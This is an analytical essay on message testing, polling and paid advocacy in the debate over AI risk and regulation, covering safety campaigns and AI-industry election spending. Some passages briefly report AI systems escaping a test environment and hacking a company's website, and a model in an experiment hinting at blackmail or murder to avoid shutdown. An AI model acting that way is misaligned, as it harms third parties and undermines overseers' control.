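# Message testing and paid advocacy on AI risk: do optimised arguments deserve extra scepticism?

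## What is message testing, and why might it count against an argument?

Message testing means showing an audience several versions of a message and measuring how people respond, in order to choose which version to use. Advertisers and election campaigns have long relied on it. In the public argument over artificial intelligence (AI), advocates of stricter safety rules, opponents of regulation and AI companies all pay to find out which messages persuade people, and to spread them. Some of those messages concern existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. Others concern jobs, children, electricity bills or competition with China. People usually treat the fact that they find an argument convincing as a small sign in its favour. If someone picked the argument out of a dozen because audiences find it convincing, that sign is worth less, though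 it is not obvious how much less.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made this worry an accusation in 2023, in two posts on what she called "The AI Panic Campaign". According to Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, a newsletter summary of the posts, she reported that AI safety groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory were using surveys to find which narratives best convinced people that AI would cause human extinction, and were tailoring their wording by age, gender and politics. She reported that "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats. She thought the groups aimed to create enough alarm to win a moratorium on AI development or other severe restrictions. She repeated the charge in April 2024 in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's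 Bait-and-Switch*, adding that the groups also tailored messages by education, field of work and place of residence. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a hostile review of a documentary film, also reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk, had given the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among existential-risk groups.

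Advocates confirm that they test messages. Nik Samoylov, founder of the Campaign for AI Safety, wrote in *An update on the campaign for AI safety dot org* that he was spending the month on message testing, including tests of narratives that could convince people of the need for a moratorium, and he invited readers to send in their own. He also gave the campaign's balance as $2,073.24, whereas Weiss-Blatt, in *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, counted half a billion dollars behind the wider movement. Later advocates have been just as open. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported message tests on 1,063 people and argued that talk of extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. Noah C. Wilson, calling on the Effective Altruism Forum for a mass movement to slow AI down, wrote that the goal "isn't to spread panic" but to bring AI safety into the mainstream.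 Both sides therefore agree that the testing happens but disagree about what a listener should conclude from it.

### How the tests work

MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, is a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling items from small sets. Suppose a campaign has twelve messages. Each screen shows a respondent a different four, such as messages on job loss, extinction, children and data centres, and the respondent marks the best and the worst. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. If the job-loss message appears 1,000 times and people pick it as best 400 times and worst 100 times, it scores (400 − 100)/1,000 = 0.3. An extinction message that appears equally often, with 150 picks as best and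 350 as worst, scores −0.2. Researchers like the forced choice because people tend to call everything important on an ordinary rating scale. But the scores only rank the messages by preference. The top message may still be weak, and the people who preferred it may not have changed their minds about anything.

In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so that researchers can see which phrases raise or lower their ratings. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of these groups in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). It found an order of topics that worked with men and women of both ideologies: first present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then a recent incident in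 which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, and finally future catastrophe. Dial tests record momentary reactions, so the results don't show whether listeners still agreed the next day.

A randomised message experiment comes closer to measuring persuasion. Researchers randomly show people either a message or a control, which may be nothing at all, then ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers. For example, the FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three online surveys with 7,867 American adults for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Some people read a short message, which they had to keep on the screen for at least 30 seconds, while a control group went straight to the questions. The researchers turned the answers into scores from 0 to 100. If the control group averaged 55 on support for a policy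 and the readers of a message averaged 59, the researchers would attribute the four-point difference to the message, because chance alone decided who read it. Some of that difference may still be luck. When researchers compare many messages on many questions, about one comparison in twenty will show an effect at the institute's main threshold even if the messages do nothing.

Message tests can measure people's willingness to act, or their actions, as well as their opinions. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the group Social Change Lab ran a trial in March 2026 that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for similar work, also includes actions as outcomes, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

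Opinion polls measure stated support, and respondents give up nothing by saying yes. A poll published by an advocacy group is also a message, since "most voters agree with us" is an argument to put to a legislator. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and reported that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. On the other side of the regulation debate, America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. Its poll was also a message test, and under the heading "How to use this data" the project told readers that the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI can soften that support.

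None of these procedures tests whether a message is true, so a false message can rank above a true one in MaxDiff. Similarly, the finding that 86% of likely voters want an off switch doesn't establish whether engineers can build one that works.

### Testing as listening, and testing as proof

An organisation can also test messages to find out what its audience has misunderstood. Earlier research by the FrameWorks Institute had suggested that the public had a poor grasp of what AI is. So in a pilot study the institute asked 250 people to define AI, then asked them nine questions before and after showing each person one of five short definitions. Some participants initially described AI as a sentient, autonomous entity. After reading a definition, 21% said that their understanding had changed, and the two most effective definitions left people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and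 less inclined to think of it as conscious. This is much the same as a teacher trying two explanations and keeping the one that pupils follow, which we wouldn't normally call manipulation.

The comparison with teaching holds only where the institute's answers are right, though. One of the five definitions included the claim that AI cannot make predictions as humans can, and another the claim that it lacks human-like awareness or consciousness. The questionnaire's section on basic information and misconceptions included questions on whether AI can think and reason like a human and whether it can develop a consciousness. Philosophers and computer scientists argue about both. A participant who moves towards the institute's answer has learnt something only if that answer is right. The pilot also had no group that went without a definition, so the effect of reading one can't be separated from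 the effect of answering the same questions twice. The institute's later experiments measured support for policies as well as understanding, so informing and persuading went on in the same survey, as they probably usually do.

A bolder defence is that passing message tests counts in an argument's favour. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tougher treatment of large technology companies, argued this shortly before the US elections of November 2026. For *The AI Election* (2026), the group searched the captions of broadcast advertisements and the advertising libraries of Meta and Google, and found what it calls tech accountability messages in 136 races for Congress and state governor. It reasoned that campaigns do not put serious money behind a message without polling, message testing and vetting, and therefore called it "profound and decisive" that over 130 Democratic campaigns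 had settled on the same theme.

This is reasonable evidence that the theme wins votes, or that campaign professionals believe it does, but it is weaker than it looks. The group collected advertisements and assumed they had been tested. Its own detailed tally comes to 125 Democratic campaigns, but campaigns share consultants and copy each other, so their choices fall well short of 125 independent findings. The group also defined the theme loosely, counting search terms such as "data center", "surveillance" and "kids online" towards it.

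Even if every campaign had run its own careful test and got the same answer, that would show only that the message was popular. Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Alaska, told voters that Big Tech's data centres were pushing up their bills. Anyone who wants to know whether she was right has to look at what Alaskan utilities charge and why.

### Force, truth and completeness

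Weiss-Blatt counts testing against a message, while the Tech Oversight Project counts it in the message's favour. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the word "propaganda" covers three separate complaints: that a message feels stronger than it should, that its content is false, and that it leaves things out. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes all three in a short letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), and he could be right about any one of them and wrong about the other two. He objects to organisations that survey the public for "whatever messages will turn people against AI", which is a complaint about force. He says the public thinks data centres are far worse for the environment than they are, which is a claim about truth. He also accuses campaigners of taking a one-sided view of complex issues,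 which is a complaint about completeness.

Message testing most directly undermines an argument's force as a sign that it is true. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read one of several stories about AI harms. All the stories raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than those based on statistics, and readers' ratings of vividness accounted for the difference. A story about one victim is weaker evidence of how common a harm is than a statistic, so the stories that raised more concern gave weaker evidence on that question. A feeling of conviction is informative only to the extent that true claims produce it more often than false ones (statisticians call this comparison a likelihood ratio). If a campaign has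 chosen its messages because they produce that feeling, listeners would expect to feel it whether or not the claims are true.

Message testing doesn't affect whether a claim is true. For example, Weiss-Blatt's film review quotes the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy as saying that selling a sandwich to the public attracts more regulation than developing AI. She calls this false, and lists the consumer protection, privacy, anti-discrimination and other laws that already apply to AI. The dispute is over whether laws about what companies do with AI count as regulation of its development. A reader can work through that question by consulting the statutes, whether the line came from a focus group or Leahy improvised it.

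Completeness is harder to check, because a message can pass every fact-check and still mislead. In the same film the director asks whether anybody taught an Anthropic model to blackmail a fictional employee, and a researcher answers that it learnt to do so on its own. Weiss-Blatt objects that the experimenters had put the model under heavy pressure and worked through hundreds of prompts before they got that behaviour. She argues that viewers needed to know this to judge the result. Her own argument deserves the same scrutiny. To show that fears about data centres and water are out of proportion, she cites figures that put annual water use in Maricopa County, Arizona, at about 905 million gallons for data centres and 29 billion for golf courses. Both numbers may be correct, but a reader should still ask why she chose golf as the comparison, since 905 million gallons would look enormous next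 to the household use of one small town.

Testing gives a listener a modest reason to expect gaps of this sort, because campaigns drop the messages that score badly, and some of those may be true and relevant. But advocates left out awkward facts long before dial testing existed, and a campaign that has never tested a line can be as one-sided as one that tests everything. Ng's own rule is fairly careful. He weighs the merits of an argument and also asks whether the people making it hold a consistent position or are promoting whatever will sway the public at the moment. The second question has some value, but a change of theme is weak evidence of bad faith, since a group can sincerely hold six worries about AI and lead with the one that people will listen to.

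A message can also leave out who paid for it, and US law sets different rules for different kinds of political spender. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may campaign on issues without disclosing its donors, so its advertisements can be accurate in every sentence and still not name the people who paid for them.

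## What have AI safety advocates tested, and how did they use the results?

Early tests by AI safety groups examined whether news stories about extinction changed people's views. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, an online survey-recruitment service, for *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. Each participant read one article or watched one video, such as a short Vox explainer or a clip of Elon Musk warning about AI. Before and after, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the probability that AI would cause it. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. An average of 40% of participants moved AI up their list or added it, with a range of 26% to 64% across the surveys.

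The study had no control group. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polls the public on AI, thinks an open list question may be better at picking up the threats people think of spontaneously. Before the reading, only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI. The question works less well after the reading, because someone who has just read that AI could wipe out humanity may list it because it is fresh in their memory. The rise in the probability estimates is harder to dismiss, but participants could probably guess what the researchers hoped to see, and the Observatory did not check how long the rise lasted.

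The Existential Risk Observatory ran a follow-up in April 2023 with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven articles and videos. After an item from *The Economist*, 52% of participants moved AI up the list or added it, against about 30% after two items from Fox News. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive, but the evidence for that is thin. With 50 people per item, the 52% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the outlets' items also differed in author and argument. The Fox News video raised the average probability estimate about as much as the *Economist* item did. An article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that advanced AI will kill everyone, raised that estimate by 11 points, while another *Time* article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4.

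When the Observatory posted its first study on a forum, a reader with a similar project objected to measuring success as "X% more people now have a new nightmare to stress them out". The Observatory's representative replied that people have a right to know, and that nobody they knew wished they had not heard about climate change in the 1990s. This is a fair answer if people's new estimate of the risk is more accurate than their old one, but the study's design could not show whether it was.

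According to *An update on the campaign for AI safety dot org*, Nik Samoylov of the Campaign for AI Safety wanted to turn his message tests into a communication handbook, and he was running a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia. In a later update, the campaign reported looking for a better phrase than "God-like AI", which older people in particular had not liked. It scored the alternatives on how agreeable people found them and how much concern they raised. "Killer AI" and "uncontrollable AI" raised more concern but were less agreeable, while "superintelligent AI species" was more agreeable but raised less concern. Nothing beat "godlike AI" on both measures, so the campaign kept it as a working term, dropping the capital letter and hyphen because the version with them had scored worse. Choosing it over "killer AI" suggests that the campaign did not want only to frighten people.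 The update gives no sample size, so the differences in scores may be noise.

The Campaign for AI Safety also commissioned a poll from the Australian firm Roy Morgan, and publicised the findings that 57% of Australians thought AI created more problems than it solved and that one in five anticipated the risk of human extinction from AI within two decades. The second figure is hard to interpret, because a person who puts the risk at 1% and a person who puts it at 90% could both say they anticipate it.

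### Fear, hope and a control group

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran a better-designed study for her dissertation. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained how AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the dangers, another focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

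The frightening article raised people's view of the risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, against 2% of the control group, and the share who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers of all three articles were more supportive than the control group of having a federal agency regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased this support the most, although the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. Johanna attributes its effect to readers finding it more credible and thinking regulation more likely to work after reading it. Readers found the frightening article less credible, which limited its effect on their view of the risk. But it still moved opinion the most on a six-month pause in AI development.

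She used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results, as a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out. She warned readers that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants, a programme that funds work on existential risk, helped pay for the participants.

Even so, her control group gives the study an advantage over most of the advocates' own tests. Wilson, for example, reported that 79% of the people in a pilot test felt more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with his educational material, and that 80% became more supportive of federal regulation. These people were judging their own change of mind, and someone who has just read a page of warnings at a researcher's request may report more concern out of politeness.

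### Eighteen messages in competition

By 2025 some advocates had begun to ask whether they should talk about extinction at all. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation (a group of marketing specialists concerned with AI safety), the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent completed 15 MaxDiff screens, each showing four randomly chosen messages. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

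Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, followed by children. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, which suggests that the theme works however a campaign words it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

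Each of the 18 sentences appeared on roughly 3,500 screens, which was enough to rank them with some confidence. The results are less informative about the six themes, because only three sentences represented each one. For example, one mental health message, a first-person line about an AI therapist that left the speaker doubting what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Similarly, somebody might write an extinction message that does much better than the three tested. In the experiment reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future.

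Summaries of the result have also overstated it. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but its detailed results put the theme last or second to last for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Ben, a communications worker who wants AI safety to have a shared, neutral body for audience research, repeated the stronger claim in the 2026 post *Messages, frames and messengers*, saying that the theme came last in every demographic group.

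A bigger limitation is that MaxDiff scores are only relative. If all 18 messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero, however strong or weak the messages are overall. Messages with very different scores may also have similar effects on behaviour. For example, a jobs message might get 12 people in a hundred to sign a petition, and an extinction message 11. If most people can tell that the jobs message appeals to them slightly more, they will choose it repeatedly, and the extinction message will score much lower.

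The researchers didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, and they didn't count signatures. They asked respondents to predict their own behaviour, which people do poorly. In the study's focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme, jobs, may therefore lead people to retrain rather than contact their representative.

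For the same reason, the study doesn't contradict the earlier experiments. A message about extinction can do worse than a message about jobs and still raise a reader's estimate of the risk, as Johanna's frightening article did. Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage weakly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and did not test it on AI.

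They recommend mobilising people over everyday harms and turning that pressure into laws that also cover the larger dangers. For example, public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and regulators could later use the same measures against catastrophic risks. The authors compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". They admit that the strategy might not work. A campaign about chatbots and children could end with age limits on chatbots, and legislators might then feel that they had dealt with AI.

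They also regard stories of individual deaths as useful for campaigning "regardless of how common they may be". One example is the news coverage of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old whose suicide followed conversations with a chatbot, which leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They used a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries to identify the groups that would be easiest to mobilise. These include the Tech-Positive Urbanites, who are educated, heavy users of AI and fear for their own jobs, and the World Guardians, who tend to be older and better off and worry more about society than about themselves. Weiss-Blatt had accused safety groups of tailoring their messages to different audiences, and these three organisations published a guide to doing so.

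### From famous names to a real incident

Each script in the Engagious dial tests was meant to lead listeners from everyday harms to catastrophe. The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. According to Engagious, liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and, as Fortune (2026) reported, hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reported "a sizable persuasive effect" and wrote that listeners stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

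The finding is plausible, but the two rounds were not a controlled comparison. They took place two to three weeks apart, while more details of the incident were coming out, and the script changed in other ways besides adding the incident. The new version acknowledged more openly that AI risk sounds like Hollywood science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received because users did not think it was true of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. The summary gives no group sizes or dial scores, so readers cannot check whether "sizable" is accurate.

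If the incident did make the difference, the listeners had some reason to respond as they did. A report that AI agents have already broken out and hacked somebody is better evidence of what such systems can do than even a famous executive's opinion. But it doesn't show that a later system could kill everyone, so the script had to add that claim.

Engagious also played participants an optimistic script for the other side, and concluded that it "contained a wide variety of weak arguments". Listeners did not believe its promises about health, food and economic growth, or its picture of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. But the testers who included this script were also refining the safety script, and an industry consultant with two rounds of testing might have produced a stronger one. It might have used a concern raised by some conservative men in the groups, that regulation would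 restrict America but not China. Most of those men wanted a binding international agreement, so the concern did not necessarily turn them against regulation.

The summary doesn't identify who paid for the research. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including an emergency off switch and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The testers still set out to make catastrophe more believable in the second round, which suggests that the client wanted more than support for new laws.

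Events in September 2026 were a further reason not to treat message rankings as permanent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation post about the danger to humanity, and "an online panic erupted", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Legislators and investors were now considering the theme that had come last in the MaxDiff study eleven months earlier. Fortune suggested that the OpenAI incident had given people a tangible example of AI going rogue, and that worries about data centres and jobs had made them more willing to listen. That explanation would fit the order of topics that Engagious recommends, but it is a journalist's account of why a post went viral, not a test result. Trippenbach and colleagues might also reply that they were writing about lasting mobilisation rather than a week of panic.

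### Paying people who already have an audience

Safety groups have also been paying to reach larger audiences. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Together, the two videos got more than 400 times as many views as the whole channel. Titles of this kind of advocacy video include "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

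Other groups fund creators more broadly. The Future of Life Institute told the newspaper that it had paid for 30 projects since launching a digital media programme the year before, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60% of their output in that time dealt with AI's impact on society. Videos about automation at work and videos about catastrophe both counted. The fellowship did not formally require creators to reach a particular conclusion, but it ended with an event where campaigners advised them on how to talk about extinction.

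The sponsors were fairly open with the newspaper about this. Hank Green, the SciShow presenter, said in a statement that he wanted to expose his viewers to a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts human extinction. He wrote that his own inclination was that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The Inquirer does not report what ControlAI paid for either video or how the videos labelled the sponsorship. The label matters more to a viewer than an interview in a newspaper, because somebody who watches a trusted presenter explain a danger will naturally assume the presenter is worried about it.

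Creators also run their own tests without a polling firm. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety for a channel with more than 300,000 subscribers, described a video on one of Anthropic's experiments, where a chatbot that faced being switched off hinted that it might use blackmail to prevent this. The video flopped. Spartz then found another detail deep in the company's paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. This is a crude experiment because YouTube might have promoted the video later anyway, and a view shows only that somebody clicked. But it is quick and free, and any creator can repeat it until a title works.

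### Which harm should come first?

Several groups still lead with the risk of extinction. PauseAI, which organises protests calling for a halt to developing the most powerful systems, says it works to bring "the catastrophic risk frame" into the mainstream and has built a presence in more than 15 countries on $600,000 since 2023. ControlAI took the same message to politicians. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that one in three of the legislators it met had publicly backed its campaign, which describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems.

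A signature is a better measure than a survey answer in one respect, because a politician who signs a public statement about extinction risks some embarrassment. However, the legislators had all agreed to a meeting, and ControlAI did not brief half of them about jobs instead to see whether more would sign. A private conversation with an expert who can answer questions is also very different from a sentence on a survey screen. So extinction could be a good opening with legislators and a bad one with the general public. ControlAI's advice to supporters is consistent with this. *Talking to friends and the public* tells them to begin with whatever already matters to the listener, and suggests a comparison with climate change.

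The case for starting with nearer harms has some support from people who rejected the extinction message. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About a quarter of Americans disagreed with it. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of people to explain their answers. The most common reason they gave for disagreeing was that other problems were more pressing. Someone who accepts that AI might kill everyone one day can still care more about this year's rent, and will then choose jobs in a MaxDiff question.

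For some organisations, the nearer harms are the main concern. Ben describes a field divided into two camps that barely talk to each other, with groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute working on bias, surveillance and employment, and other groups working on extinction. A group in the first camp that tests messages about jobs is looking for the best way to express its main concern, whereas an extinction-focused group that does the same is looking for a way to interest people in a different one. Whether that is insincere is a separate question from whether it works.

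PauseAI and Trippenbach and colleagues both think that politicians will not act without public pressure, and PauseAI quotes a member of the European Parliament who said so. They differ over what the public has to believe. A movement worried about jobs will probably be larger than one that fears extinction, but it might stop campaigning once the government has paid for retraining, which would give people who fear extinction no reason to stop.

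Advocates may be able to avoid the choice by campaigning for policies that people support for different reasons. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer about a shared declaration of AI policy priorities, with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". Its supporters ranged from Steve Bannon to Ralph Nader and included labour unions and a conservative think tank. Many of them don't share the movement's worst fears. Judging by the Engagious groups, they may not need to share those fears to support measures like incident reporting and an off switch. A pause in AI development is a much bigger demand, and in Johanna's experiment fear was a major driver of support for one.

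## What have industry groups and rival election committees paid to say about AI?

The election committees that AI companies and investors fund often campaign without mentioning AI. Two networks account for most of the committees' spending. Leading the Future wants a single federal law that overrides the states' own AI rules, and Public First Action wants binding safeguards on the most powerful systems. In the 2026 elections for Congress, both paid for advertisements about Donald Trump and other familiar subjects, while the industry's non-profits ran separate campaigns about China and data centres.

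### Leading the Future and its three arms

Leading the Future is a super PAC that launched in August 2025. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, used federal filings to trace $125 million of its network's money to OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Leading the Future leaves most of the advertising to other committees. By early November 2026, it had paid out roughly $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, a super PAC that targets Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans.

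The two people in charge also come from different parties. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, Zac Moffatt co-founded the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto previously worked for the Democrats Andrew Cuomo and Chuck Schumer. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish hostile ones.

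The third arm, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) non-profit led by Nathan Leamer, another former Targeted Victory executive. It runs ads about issues rather than candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first months, mainly to argue that the federal government rather than the states should regulate AI.

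Moffatt and Vlasto present all this as self-defence. They told the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" was trying to slow down AI and keep American workers from benefiting, and that their network would be the counterforce. They also promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation" of what they called ideological groups. Their description has some basis, since safety groups lobby for laws that would slow some AI development, but few of them would say they want to keep workers from benefiting.

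Vlasto's other justification is China. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he listed the protection of children, privacy, intellectual property and jobs, and asked whether people would rather the United States or China controlled that process. Almost any American would choose the United States, but the question assumes that stricter American rules would hand control to China, which his opponents dispute.

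A few days later the non-profit began showing policymakers a 30-second advertisement that called for AI standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property. Jobs and children were also the two highest-scoring themes when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages for a movement to restrain AI. Groups can evidently use the same popular theme to promote opposite policies. A parent who worries about chatbots might back a strict state law or a federal law that overrides it, depending on which group reaches them first.

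### Public First Action and Anthropic's $40 million

Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First Action, which is also a 501(c)(4) and funds three super PACs. Koltai found that by early November 2026 it had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and $1 million to Public First PAC, which works with both parties and passes nearly all its money to the other two.

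Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic (2026) announced a first gift of $20 million in February, citing the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, and the possibility that AI systems will act outside their users' control. It gave another $20 million in July. According to Anthropic (2026), Public First Action can use the $40 million only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate.

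Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* concluded that these terms severely limited what the money could do against a much richer opponent. Public First Action still gave its super PACs $24.3 million. If it has kept to Anthropic's terms, all of that came from other donors, whom it doesn't have to name. It had other money to draw on. On 30 June, when Anthropic had announced only its first gift, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A restricted gift can also help with elections indirectly, by paying for educational work that the group might otherwise have funded with money it can spend on candidates.

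Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

Public First Action has described its work as a fight against "Big Tech". Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* pointed out that the group's only disclosed donor was a technology company, then worth $380 billion. The slogan has some truth, since Leading the Future's donors include some of the richest investors in the industry. But a voter who hears it will probably not picture one AI company paying to oppose another AI company's president and investors. Public First Action also adjusts its approach to its audience. Baeza Garcia's (2026) *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* reported that in July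 the group announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards.

Some groups that want tougher rules are hostile to both networks' money. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, calls them AI Populists. Guardrails Alliance draws on teachers' unions and employees of AI companies, and Tomorrow Together has leaders from Democratic campaigns. They are concerned with who controls AI rather than whether it will cause a catastrophe. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", so it is using its own spending to tell candidates whose help to refuse.

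### Meta's separate committees

Meta has focused mostly on state politics. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) reported that the company was putting "tens of millions" of dollars into the American Technology Excellence Project. A Republican operative and a Democratic consulting firm run the committee, which supports candidates for state office from both parties. Meta also has a California committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* lists $2.8 million in contributions and $1.4 million in spending for a third committee with ties to the company.

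Meta's stated reason is that state legislatures are producing badly drafted AI laws. PYMNTS quotes the company's promise to support candidates who "embrace AI development" and defend American technological leadership. That statement is more open about what the funder wants from candidates than many AI-funded election advertisements are.

### Election advertisements that leave out AI

For the Bellingcat study, Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for or against candidates in the 2026 elections. She drew her examples from Google's public archive of political advertisements, and used federal filings to trace the committee named on each advertisement to the network that funded it. The filings matter because viewers cannot see a link to AI in committee names such as Think Big and Jobs and Democracy.

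She found that both networks praised or criticised Trump depending on the voters they wanted to reach. In Utah, Think Big recommended the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", the name of Trump's movement. In Texas, American Mission recommended the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. Public First Action's committees did much the same in Texas, where Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred.

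None of those four advertisements mentioned AI, and Koltai found that both networks' advertisements often left it out. NBC News had noted at the start of the year that the two networks' first advertisements in Texas and North Carolina did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on air time for the Gober advertisement, in which the closest thing to AI policy was his support for investing in Texan technology to "defeat China". In Oregon, according to ArcaMax, the AI industry funded messages telling voters that the Democrat Val Hoyle stood up to big drug companies.

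A simpler explanation for both networks than public distrust of AI is that they want a friendly legislator in office and use whatever is most likely to get that person elected. Distrust may explain Leading the Future's approach, since a candidate would gain nothing from an AI investor's praise. It explains Public First Action's approach less well, because the group's call for safeguards is popular in polls.

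These advertisements may be accurate, and they contain no argument about AI for a careful listener to discount. They omit the reason for the spending, so a Texan Republican could vote for Gober because of that advertisement without learning that people with a stake in AI law had paid for it. Koltai's study covers online video, and the networks may have said more about AI in letters or at voters' doors.

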